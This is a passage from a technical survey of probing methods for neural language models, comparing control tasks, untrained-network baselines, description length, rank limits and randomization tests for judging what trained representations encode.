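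However, the result does not show that the layer uses context to determine a word's part of speech. The control task requires the probe to tell "cat" from "dog", while tagging only requires it to recognize both as nouns. If training moved all nouns closer together in the layer, the control score would fall without hurting the tagging score. That would be a real effect of training on the representation, but the layer could still be storing each word's most common part of speech regardless of the sentence.

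Selectivity can also rise when the network doesn't change. Limiting the probe's rank to 10 raised it by 7.0 points on ELMo's first layer, because the probe had less capacity to memorize. A network layer that discarded details about rare words could have a similar effect. The comparison with the second layer has another problem, because that layer is farther from the word vectors. Hewitt and Liang report only one score for the untrained network, not one for each layer, so part of the drop in control accuracy could come from depth rather than training. They also report no error margins, which matters for a difference of 0.3 points.

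With a nonlinear probe, the accuracy gain disappears. The untrained network scores 97.1% and ELMo's second layer scores 97.0%, but selectivity is still higher for ELMo's second layer (8.8) than for the untrained network (1.6).

The task of finding the word that each word depends on gives clearer evidence that training matters. A bilinear probe scored 79.9% on the untrained network and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer. Selectivity rose by 11.0 points, of which 9.8 came from better accuracy on the real task. Tagging is so easy from words alone that accuracy has little room to improve, but finding the word that another depends on requires information about the rest of the sentence.

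### Shuffled labels do not measure memorization

Many papers use a simpler check that is easily confused with a control task. They shuffle the labels across examples, so two occurrences of "run" can get different labels. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes sort hidden states into three classes by the state of the available evidence. On 13 language models, the probes scored between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels and 0.332 on average with shuffled ones, where guessing would give 0.333.

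In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) trained probes on models that process images and text to detect whether the image was blank. The probes reached an accuracy of at least 0.99 in the best layer of every model. As a check, Hong and Quan split 1,000 hidden states from ordinary images evenly into two arbitrary classes and fitted the same probe. Its accuracy averaged between 0.478 and 0.486 on three models, and no layer exceeded 0.53.

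A sound procedure would almost certainly have given this result. The labels of held-out examples are random and unrelated to the training examples, so no probe can predict them better than chance. Even the nonlinear probe that learned 92.8% of Hewitt and Liang's control labels would score at chance on shuffled ones, despite its large capacity for memorization, and so would any probe on an untrained network.

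Shuffled labels can reveal mistakes, such as putting the same examples in both the training and test sets, but they cannot show how much of the score on the real labels comes from memorizing recurring words.

The two methods are easy to mix up because both use random labels. Barez and colleagues, for example, define a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, without saying that all occurrences of a word must share a label. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark a fixed random answer from A to D and calls this a control task in the sense of Hewitt and Liang. But if each question occurs only once, memorizing these answers doesn't help on held-out questions. Control accuracy should then be close to 25%, which makes selectivity about the same as accuracy minus chance.

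Researchers can also prevent memorization from helping by keeping test words out of the training set. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does this for probes that count how often a letter occurs in a word. No word or token appears in both sets, and the paper argues that a control task is therefore unnecessary. This is correct about memorizing whole words, since a control probe could only guess on such a split. But the split does not show how well a probe would score on an untrained network. Such a probe might do better than chance if it could tell how many tokens a word has, because longer words tend to contain more of any letter.

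### Adapting the control to position and word pairs

A probe can memorize features other than word identity, so a control task should assign its random labels according to whichever feature offers the easiest shortcut.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copy a hidden state from the reasoning a model writes before answering into a run in which the model has to answer immediately. They label the state positive if the model then answers correctly. They train a linear probe to predict this label from the state.

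States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by working out a state's position and predicting the usual success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas use two controls for this:

- *The origin control* gives all states at the same position one random label. A probe can learn it only by recognizing positions.
- *The within-position control* shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Every position keeps its true success rate, but a state's label no longer depends on its content.

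The metric for the probes is AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The table shows averages over 25 tasks.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Both controls score above 0.5, so the hidden states contain some information about position. The within-position control is the more direct test because it contains the actual shortcut. Success rates by position alone account for 0.552 of Llama's probe score, and the remaining 0.284 must come from differences between states at the same position. One of Qwen's 25 probes, for questions about causal judgment, had almost no selectivity on either measure (−0.021 and 0.042), but its AUROC of 0.524 was already close to chance.

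The same method could work for words. If the real part-of-speech labels were shuffled among all occurrences of each word type, "the" would still be a determiner and "run" would still be a noun or a verb at its usual rates, but the labels would no longer depend on the sentence. Subtracting the score on these shuffled labels from the score on the real ones would then measure how much a probe gains from context. The standard control task does not measure this, because its arbitrary labels are much harder to learn than the words' usual parts of speech.

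*Refit the Probe* (2026) preserves positional patterns in another way. Its probes track a changing quantity through a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The control moves the whole series of labels from one sequence to another. Across ten such shuffles and three model seeds, the control probes did no better than guessing the most likely label for each position, while the real probes scored at least 0.938. This rules out position as the explanation but, as with any shuffle between examples, provides little evidence about whether the probes memorized the inputs.

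Wang and colleagues adapt the control to sequences of two or three tokens. Some of their probes predict how likely one token is to follow another, which depends on the pair, so they give each pair a random target and use different pairs for training and testing. Nothing the control probe memorizes in training can then help it predict the targets of the test pairs.

Their design leaves another shortcut open, however. The test set contains only pairs whose individual tokens both occur in the training set. The quantity that the probe predicts can be split as follows:

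log p(current | previous) = log p(current) + association between the two

The first term on the right depends only on the current token, so a probe can memorize it from other pairs that contain the token. A control with one random target per current token would detect this memorization, but a control with a random target for every pair does not.

Wang and colleagues address the problem by probing the association term separately. On the one-billion-parameter version of Pythia, the best layer explained 82% of the variation in the log-probabilities of pairs and 63% in the association term. For three-token sequences, it explained 76% of the variation in the log-probabilities but only 18% of the variation in the earliest token's contribution. The high score for three-token sequences thus came mostly from information about shorter sequences.

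### When the two baselines disagree

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case where a control task and an untrained network lead to opposite conclusions. To read labels from GPT-2 without placing a classifier on top of it, they kept the network frozen and trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens. The prefix goes at the start of the text and steers GPT-2 toward producing a token that stands for the correct label.

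They compared this method with a linear probe (logistic regression on the last layer) and a nonlinear probe on a learned mixture of layers. The table gives their part-of-speech tagging accuracies in percent. All the weights in the untrained GPT-2 are random, including the embeddings.

| Method | Trained, real | Trained, control | Selectivity | Untrained, real | Untrained, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
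| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Always choosing the most common part of speech would score 12.58%. Prompting barely beat this on the untrained network, while the other two methods did much better. This suggests that prompting learns very little on its own and that its high score on the trained network reflects what GPT-2 encodes. But prompting also had the highest control accuracy and the lowest selectivity on the trained network, which suggests that it learns a lot on its own.

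Li, Cotterell and Sachan dispute Hewitt and Liang's assumption that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". They found that control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. When the network's weights were random, control accuracy fell by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the nonlinear probe and 67 for prompting.

Control accuracy is better understood as a measure of how much a particular probe can memorize from a particular network than as a measure of the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe has to identify the word from its hidden state before it can recall the label, and their results differ between ELMo's layers with the same type of probe. Selectivity does not require control accuracy to measure the probe alone.

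Prompting can memorize, even though it fails on the untrained network. On the trained network, it learned arbitrary labels for about three quarters of the words, so some of its 94.28% on the real task could also come from memorization. The untrained baseline did not reveal this because the prefix influences the answer only through GPT-2's own layers, and when those layers are random, they do no useful processing for the prefix to steer. Li, Cotterell and Sachan similarly suggest that noise in the random network hinders learning.

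The low scores on the untrained GPT-2 should also be read with caution, because each method trained for only one pass through the data. That may be too little for an untrained transformer's hidden states, which are very similar to one another.

### Why a comparison needs both

A control task cannot replace an untrained network because selectivity can be high without training. In Hewitt and Liang's comparison, selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 26.0 for ELMo's first layer. Someone who measured only ELMo's first layer could easily attribute all 26.0 to training the recurrent layers.

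Real labels are easier to learn than arbitrary ones even when the recurrent layers are random. One reason is that rare words are often nouns, so a probe that predicts "noun" for unfamiliar words is often right. Another is that the network's word vectors are trained, so similar words are near each other. In the untrained GPT-2, where the embeddings are random too, selectivity was only 2 to 5 points.

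An untrained network cannot replace a control task either. Zhang and Bowman had already found that untrained recurrent networks tag almost as well as trained ones. Compared only with an untrained network, ELMo's second layer seems to add almost nothing, and this comparison would not show the large difference in how easily a probe can identify words.

It is best to report accuracy on both the real and control tasks, for both the trained and untrained networks. Selectivity alone is ambiguous because training can change control accuracy in either direction. For the linear probe on GPT-2, training raised accuracy by 50.7 points on the real task and 13.0 on the control task, so selectivity rose by only 37.7 points. On ELMo's second layer, control accuracy fell, so selectivity rose by more than real-task accuracy did.

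Word identity also complicates comparisons of selectivity between layers. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a control task for part-of-speech tagging in six languages and applied it to seven models. Selectivity was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and fell slightly at the end. They interpret this pattern as showing where the models encode syntax. But word identity is usually easiest to read near the embeddings, which could raise control accuracy and lower selectivity in early layers even if the probe tags parts of speech equally well there.

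The way a model splits words can also affect selectivity. Aduah and Meyer represent each word by the hidden state of its first piece but assign control labels to whole words. If "walked" and "walking" both begin with the piece "walk", they have the same vector at the embedding layer but probably different control labels. When the labels differ, the probe cannot predict both correctly, which lowers control accuracy and raises selectivity for reasons unrelated to the probe's capacity.

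Some tasks do not allow a standard control task. Aduah and Meyer could not use one for classifying news articles by topic, because the label belongs to the whole text and not to a word. They also decided against one for recognizing names of people and places, because a name can have several words and it is unclear how to assign random labels to such a group. For both tasks, they used networks with random weights instead.

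## Limiting the probe: training data, description length and rank

With enough labelled data, a probe can score almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If two networks both preserve their input, their hidden states contain the same information about any property of the text and can differ only in how easily a probe extracts it.

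### Every lossless network contains the same information

Pimentel and colleagues measure the information in a representation R about a label T as

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the average number of bits needed to state the label without seeing the representation, and H(T | R) is the number still needed after seeing it. With four equally common labels, H(T) is 2 bits, and a representation that always narrows the choice to two equally likely labels provides 1 bit of information.

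They assume that no two sentences produce the same hidden states, so the hidden states R determine the sentence S. By the data processing inequality, R cannot contain more information about T than S does. But S is also a function of R, so the inequality also holds in the other direction and the two amounts must be equal. The proof does not require the network to have been trained.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved the assumption for transformers that read from left to right. They treat the squared distance between the last hidden states of two different prompts as a function of the weights. With smooth activation functions, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has no chance of hitting. They rule out the first case by giving one example of weights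 for which the distance is not zero. The prompts therefore have different hidden states at initialization, with probability one, and gradient descent with ordinary step sizes preserves this. The theorem ignores the rounding of numbers in computers, but in billions of comparisons on six trained language models, they found no two prompts with the same hidden state.

If "the network encodes X" means that the hidden states contain information about X, it is as true of an untrained network as of a trained one, so it cannot support the softmax explanation. A claim about training has to specify a probe and its resources. An example is the claim that a linear probe fitted to 400 sentences predicts parts of speech better from the trained network than from the untrained one.

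The information-theoretic definition also gives odd results for factual knowledge. By that definition, the word "Paris" contains the city's latitude, because the name determines the number. Mutual information assumes an ideal decoder that already has the mapping from names to latitudes, while a real probe has to learn it from examples.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. A probe's average loss equals H(T | R) plus an error that is never negative, so a better probe gives a closer estimate of the information. They also object to selectivity because it penalizes memorization, which is part of knowing a language. This advice makes sense for estimating the amount of information, but they also prove that this amount does not depend on the network.

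Their experiments show that real probes do not reach this ideal. They compared mBERT with fastText, which gives each word type one trained vector, on part-of-speech tagging in 11 languages. In theory, mBERT's hidden states contain at least as much information as the word vectors, since the hidden states identify the word. But in six languages the estimated information was lower for mBERT. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the tag remained with mBERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the limited training data and call for a formal definition of ease of extraction.

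### Training the probe on less data

One way to measure how easily a probe can learn the labels is to give it fewer examples. In 2018, Zhang and Bowman did this with recurrent networks, fitting a nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units to all, 10% or 1% (about 400) of the newspaper training sentences. The table shows tagging accuracy in percent for the best recurrent layer of an untrained network and of a language model trained on 63 million sentences. The look-up table gives each word its most frequent label.

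| Probe training data | Look-up table | Untrained network | Language model | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |

The language model lost 2.1 points when the probe was trained on 1% of the data instead of all of it, while the untrained network lost 19.2 and fell below the look-up table. On a harder task with 1,327 labels that describe how each word combines with its neighbors, the language model's lead over the untrained network also grew, from 7.7 points with all the data to 23.0 with 1%.

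With 1% of the training data, a probe on the untrained network's embedding layer reached 79.1% accuracy, more than a probe on either recurrent layer. The untrained recurrent layers mix each word with its context, which helps only if the probe has enough examples to learn what the mixtures mean. A probe on a trained network needs fewer examples because the network gives similar words similar representations.

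Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes with a lot of data memorize combinations of neighboring words and their labels. To test whether the hidden states make this possible, they trained a classifier to identify a word from the hidden state at another position, such as "I" from the state at "NLP" in "I love NLP". The possible answers were about 1,000 words of medium frequency. Every trained network did worse on this test than the untrained ones. In both trained and untrained networks, the first layer was better for immediate neighbors and the second was generally better for more distant words.

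The result supports their explanation, because the untrained states contain the information a memorizing probe would need. It also shows that the trained networks' better tagging does not come from remembering neighboring words better. But it does not show directly that the tagging probe used the neighbors' identities.

The amount of probe training data can reverse the comparison between trained and untrained networks. Zhang and Bowman also tested autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input sentence. One autoencoder, trained on five million sentences, scored 92.1% with all the probe data, 1.6 points below the untrained network. With 1% of the data, it scored 81.1%, 6.6 points above the untrained network. Training therefore seems to hurt or help depending on how much data the probe has, and testing with only one amount would show only one of these effects.

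*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) defines information relative to the amount of training data. It compares a probe that sees the representation with a baseline that sees only how often each label occurs, both fit on the same N examples. The information available after N examples is the baseline's average loss on new data minus the probe's. It starts at zero and can become negative if the probe overfits. On English part-of-speech tagging, random word vectors slowly approached fastText as N grew. This matches the theory, since both identify the word equally well.

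This convergence requires a probe flexible enough to represent the true relationship. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that a more limited probe converges to the information that its family of functions can extract. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) measures this information in the layers of language models and points out that computation can create it. A linear probe can therefore extract different amounts of information from a trained and an untrained network, even with unlimited data. Even when the accuracy gap on a large data set is small, the probe may learn much faster from one network than from the other.

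### Measuring description length

Description length combines the results for several data sizes into one number. Voita and Titov imagine a sender who has the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe and it gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. The label needs almost no bits when p is close to 1, and 1 bit when p is 1/2.

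The receiver does not start with a trained probe. In the online code, both sides build it as they go:

1. The sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
2. Both sides fit the same probe to the labels sent so far, with the same random seed.
3. The sender uses that probe to encode the next block.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the labels have been sent.

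The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states)

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the numbers of labels sent after each block, and pᵢ is the probe fitted to the first tᵢ labels.

Suppose there are 100 labels of four kinds, so each label takes 2 bits to encode without a probe. The table gives made-up code lengths for a trained and an untrained network.

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has seen | Trained, bits per label | Untrained, bits per label |
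|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 21–50 | 20 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 51–100 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| **Total bits** | | **57.5** | **104** |

Now suppose a probe fitted to all 100 labels needs 0.2 bits per label on either network. The final probes are equally good, but the code for the untrained network is 81% longer because its probe learned more slowly.

Voita and Titov interpret the length of the online code minus the final probe's loss as the number of bits needed to describe the probe. Here the final loss is 20 bits in total, so the probe takes 37.5 bits to describe for the trained network and 84 for the untrained one. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this interpretation by proving that the difference is an upper bound on one measure of the parameters' description length.

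Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It treats each weight as a probability distribution and uses fewer bits for weights that do not need much precision. The variational code requires a special probe and a different loss function, while the online code works with an ordinary probe.

They applied both codes to ELMo and to a version whose layers above the word vectors contained random orthonormal matrices. The table gives the results for the first layer above the word vectors, with online code lengths in thousands of bits and accuracies as percentages.

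| Label to predict | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, trained | Code, word vectors only | Code, random | Code, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 95.7 | 97.8 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Type of phrase | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Grammatical relation | 90.3 | 94.0 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Semantic role | 84.4 | 91.9 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 90.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 65 | 51 |

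For part of speech, the accuracies of the trained and random versions differ by only 2.1 points, but the code for the random version is 53% longer. Accuracy seems insensitive here partly because both scores are near 100%. The error rate almost doubles, from 2.2% for the trained version to 4.3% for the random one.

Code lengths also measure how much the random layers contribute. Compared with the word vectors alone, the trained layers shorten the code for part of speech by 270,000 bits and the random layers by 168,000, or 62% as much. The figure is 68% for grammatical relations but only 12% for types of phrase and 9% for semantic roles. On the last task in the table, the random layers make the code longer. Voita and Titov compare compression ratios (the length of a code without a probe divided by the length of the online code) and conclude that context helps the random version at most half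 as much as the trained one. Measured in bits, however, it helps more than half as much for part of speech and grammatical relations.

Both versions use ELMo's trained word vectors, so the differences measure only what the trained upper layers add.

Description length depends less on the probe's settings than accuracy does. On ELMo's word vectors, Voita and Titov's default probe was more accurate on arbitrary labels than on real parts of speech, but encoding the arbitrary labels took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the parts of speech. They tested ten probes of different sizes and depths. Eight were more accurate on the arbitrary labels, but the arbitrary labels took more bits to encode with all ten.

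But the description length grows without limit as the data set grows, as Pimentel and Cotterell point out, so lengths are comparable only between codes for the same labels. Papers also define the compression ratio differently. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies the online code to gender and divides the online length by the length without a probe, so a lower ratio means better compression, the opposite of Voita and Titov's convention.

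### Limiting the rank

A third approach restricts how much of the hidden state the probe can use. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, first multiply the hidden state by a matrix that reduces it to d numbers. A nonlinear probe then predicts the label from those numbers. They train the matrix and the probe together for each value of d and look for the smallest d that satisfies

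best accuracy on the full state − accuracy on d dimensions ≤ 0.05

On the first layer of BERT, the probe needed 5 of the 768 dimensions to predict parts of speech with 84% accuracy, and 128 to predict arbitrary labels. On an untrained BERT, it needed 14 dimensions for parts of speech and was considerably less accurate.

The tolerance is relative to each network's own best score, so the untrained network had an easier target to reach with its 14 dimensions. It might need many more to reach 84% accuracy, or might never reach it. The rule can also make a poor representation look compact, because if no probe can predict a label better than chance, one dimension is enough to come within five points of the best score. Hernandez and Andreas trained one probe for each configuration, so the figures of 5 and 14 have no error margins.

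A lower rank does not mean a better representation. A probe on BERT's embedding layer needed 4 dimensions and reached 81% accuracy, while one on layer 8 needed 7 and reached 88%. Plotting accuracy against rank for both the trained and untrained networks therefore gives a useful comparison.

The number of labels limits how much we can learn from a linear probe's rank. A linear probe with K labels has one row of weights per label, and adding the same vector to every row does not change its predictions, so at most K − 1 directions can affect them. With 45 parts of speech, a rank limit of 10 is a real restriction. With two labels, a linear probe always uses a single direction, so we learn nothing about the network from its rank. Hernandez and Andreas avoid this problem by using a nonlinear probe, but their method then measures how many dimensions contain the information, not whether it can be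 linearly decoded from them. On BERT's first layer, a linear probe that was also limited to five dimensions, though not necessarily the same ones, scored 85%.

Hernandez and Andreas also tested whether BERT uses such dimensions. They removed from BERT's last layer a 3-dimensional subspace that distinguishes verb forms. BERT became worse at choosing a verb form that agreed with the subject, but it still predicted a verb where one was needed. Neither data size nor description length identifies a subspace that researchers could remove.

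### When the measures agree and what they cost

A network should do better on all three measures if it puts examples with the same label close together and separates the groups along a few directions. A probe can then locate the groups from a few examples, the labels can be encoded briefly, and most dimensions are unnecessary. On part-of-speech tagging, trained networks did better on all three measures, although the three studies used different networks.

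Description length and rank can disagree when one direction contains a label but other variation obscures it. If a yes/no concept shifts the hidden state slightly along one direction and thousands of unrelated features produce larger shifts, the rank is 1, but a probe may need many examples to find the direction. Results for ELMo show a similar pattern. From the word vectors to the first layer, Voita and Titov's code for parts of speech shrank from 173,000 to 96,000 bits, while Hernandez and Andreas's dimension count fell only from 6 to 5.

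The online and variational codes can rank trained and random networks differently. When the task was to judge whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the online code for ELMo's second layer was shorter with the trained version (55,000 bits against 65,000), but the variational code was slightly shorter with the random one.

| Measure | What it assumes | Extra probe training per network |
|---|---|---|
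| Accuracy with less data | The chosen sizes are informative, and small samples still represent the task | One fit for each size |
| Online code | Both networks get the same labels, in the same order and blocks, and the same kind of probe | Ten fits, which together use about as many examples as one full fit |
| Rank | An easily extracted property occupies few dimensions, and the tolerance is reasonable | More than 30 full fits in Hernandez and Andreas's search |

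All three methods can reuse stored hidden states, so the network does not have to run again. Refitting the probe on 1% of the data takes the least computation. The online code takes more, but only about as much as a second ordinary probe, because Voita and Titov's ten probes train on portions of the labels that roughly double in size, from 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% up to 50%. Those fits also provide the learning curve, so the data-size comparison then takes almost no extra computation. Limiting rank is worth the extra computation when the claim is about a small number of directions.

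### Results on current language models

Recent work uses data size mostly to decide how many examples a safety monitor needs. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, fitted probes to Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT with 10 to 590 synthetic conversations. Each learning curve has the form

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ)

where n is the number of examples, L the starting level, U the level that the curve approaches and k its steepness. The number m is the half-gain size, at which the probe has made half of its eventual improvement.

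The median half-gain size was 22 examples each for recognizing high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for judging whether a reply followed the user's instructions. The difference came mostly from the variety of the data. For a single kind of conversation, the median was between 7 and 11 for all three concepts. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation worked on others, but a probe trained on one way of violating instructions worked less well on other ways. The half-gain size depends on the mix of examples as well as the network, so a comparison with an untrained network should use the same mix for both.

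Probes on other models also need few examples. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes on six Qwen3 and Llama models reached an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.89 with 90 labelled examples and between 0.89 and 0.96 with 900. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) finds that probes on larger models often need fewer positive examples.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, limited both the number of dimensions and the amount of training data. They studied whether the hidden states of 11 models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. They fitted a probe to only the directions that varied most closely with the labels. On every model, the probe did best with 2 to 8 dimensions. On GPT-2, its AUROC fell from 0.76 with 3 dimensions to 0.62 with 32, because it had too little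 data to learn to ignore the noise in the extra dimensions. A rule that picked the nearer of the two class averages reached 0.69 on GPT-2 with 25 labels, about 90% of its score with all the data.

Arithmetic concepts can need more dimensions. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports a median rank of nine and a maximum of 199 for probes on three language models. The subspaces for different concepts often overlapped, partly because the concepts depend on the same digits.

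These figures come from trained models, so they do not measure how much easier training made extraction. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) includes untrained networks. It tests eight pretrained language models on geometric constraints and varies the type of probe rather than its data or rank. In one task, where guessing scores 0.125, a linear classifier on the raw input scored 0.372 and a more flexible classifier based on decision trees scored about 0.70, so the information was already in the input. Linear probes on the pretrained models scored 0.678 to 0.720, which was 0.174 to 0.220 above the randomly initialized versions, so pretraining made the information much easier for a linear probe to extract. In a second task, probes on random networks scored 0.676 to 0.690, and pretraining raised the scores only to 0.718 to 0.739.

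## Comparing trained and untrained scores fairly

A gain of 0.04 or 0.05 over an untrained network, as in the second geometric task, could come from training, from an unlucky draw of random weights, or from a fitting procedure that suits one network better than the other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a statistical test for the unlucky draw. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for their number.

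### The randomization test

The test compares the trained network's score with the scores that random weights produce:

1. Fit a probe to the trained network and record its held-out score.
2. Draw B untrained networks, each with new random weights.
3. Fit the same kind of probe to each of them, with the same data and procedure. This gives B null scores.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the trained score) / (B + 1).

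Suppose a probe on the trained network scores 82%. The p-value depends on how many untrained networks reach 82% as well.

| Untrained networks at or above 82% | p with B = 20 | p with B = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.048 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.0495 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.059 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the result is not significant if even one of 20 untrained networks scores at least as high as the trained one, whereas with 100 untrained networks, up to four can. Since p cannot be smaller than 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of untrained networks, raising the trained score from 82% to 99% would still give p = 0.048 when B is 20.

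Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula adds 1 to both counts. If training made no difference, the trained score would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. With 20 untrained networks, it would come first by luck 1 time in 21, which is the p-value the formula gives. Without the added ones, p would be 0 for first place and 1/20 for second. A researcher with a threshold of 0.05 would count both as significant, and so find a false effect 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time.

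Testing every layer separately makes a false positive more likely, as in the salmon study. For a model with an embedding layer and 12 layers above it, the simplest correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by 13, which gives about 0.0038. A p-value that small requires at least 259 untrained networks. An alternative that needs fewer is to take the best score across all layers from each network, trained or untrained, and run one test on those scores.

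### Three experiments with 100 untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, each with B = 100. All scores come from 10-fold cross-validation, which splits the examples into ten equal parts and predicts each part with a probe trained on the other nine.

The first task was to tell positive from negative movie reviews. The experimenters averaged BERT's hidden states over each of 1,000 sentences and fitted a linear probe at every layer. Every layer of the trained model scored far above chance, but no layer's score was statistically distinguishable from those of the randomly reinitialized copies. The gap between the trained and reinitialized models tended to widen in the later layers.

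One paper tested part-of-speech tagging by fitting one logistic regression per layer to 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers scored significantly above the untrained networks. The effects were also much smaller when measured against untrained networks than against always guessing the most common tag. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers.

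The third experiment re-tested a well-known result from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 models and fitted ridge regressions (linear regressions with a penalty on large weights) to predict latitude and longitude. At 60% of the models' depth, these probes explained 88% to 91% of the variation in the coordinates (an R² of 0.88 to 0.91). Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn linear representations of space.

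They also considered a simpler explanation, that a model might represent only which country a place is in, and the probe could learn each country's coordinates from the labels. To check this, they left whole countries out of the probe's training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when countries were left out. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right position.

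The re-test used the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia and averaged the hidden states over all tokens of a name, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had used the last token. The untrained networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings and had random weights in the blocks above them. A probe on the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the last random layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and in the final layers the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation of the null scores.

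That ratio is useful because the p-value cannot go below 0.0099, however clear the result. But the random networks' scores varied so little that even a small gain would produce a high ratio, so a ratio of 25 does not mean the effect is large.

This is the only one of the three experiments that concerns next-token prediction. BERT learns to fill in a selected 15% of tokens using the context on both sides (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). The BERT results can show whether this kind of training made a property easier to decode, but the softmax explanation would need the same test on a model that predicts the next token.

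The Pythia result has a different limitation. All the networks share the trained embeddings, so the R² of 0.45 at the embeddings has no untrained score to compare it with. Next-token training may have moved the tokens of German place names closer together, or the probe may have learned from its own training data that names ending in "burg" are often in Germany. Testing a copy with random embeddings would help separate these explanations.

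*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares the results of four well-known probing studies, including one on geography, with what the input text alone can predict. Some of the studies' claims hold up against this baseline, but the text largely explains others. For place names, such a baseline would show how much a probe could learn from spelling alone.

### Low power and equivalence

A non-significant gap does not show that training added nothing, because the test may have lacked the power to detect a difference. *NLPStatTest* (2020), a toolkit for comparing language systems, defines a test's power as the probability that it detects a real difference. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) presents evidence that low-powered experiments are widespread in language processing. It adds that when a small experiment finds a significant improvement, the estimate will probably exaggerate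 the true effect or even have the wrong sign.

The power of the randomization test depends on the number of untrained networks, B, and on how much the null scores vary. If the null scores follow a normal distribution and the trained score is two standard deviations above their mean, about 2.3% of untrained networks would score at least as high. The chance of a p-value below 0.05 is then 63% with 20 untrained networks and 92% with 100.

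Drawing more untrained networks does not always help. If the trained score is only 1.5 standard deviations above the untrained mean, 6.7% of untrained networks score at least as high, and p approaches 0.067 as B grows. The researcher then has to reduce the variation among untrained scores. Larger test sets and more training examples for the probe reduce it to the extent that it comes from noise in the data rather than real differences between random networks.

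In the sentiment experiment, each probe trained on only 900 sentences, and BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions. By Cover's theorem, a linear probe can fit almost any two-way labeling of that many points, so a probe without strong regularization can fit noise. However, Zhang and Bowman found that a trained network's advantage grew when the probe had little data, so the small sample may not be the whole explanation. A replication with more sentences would be more informative than either argument.

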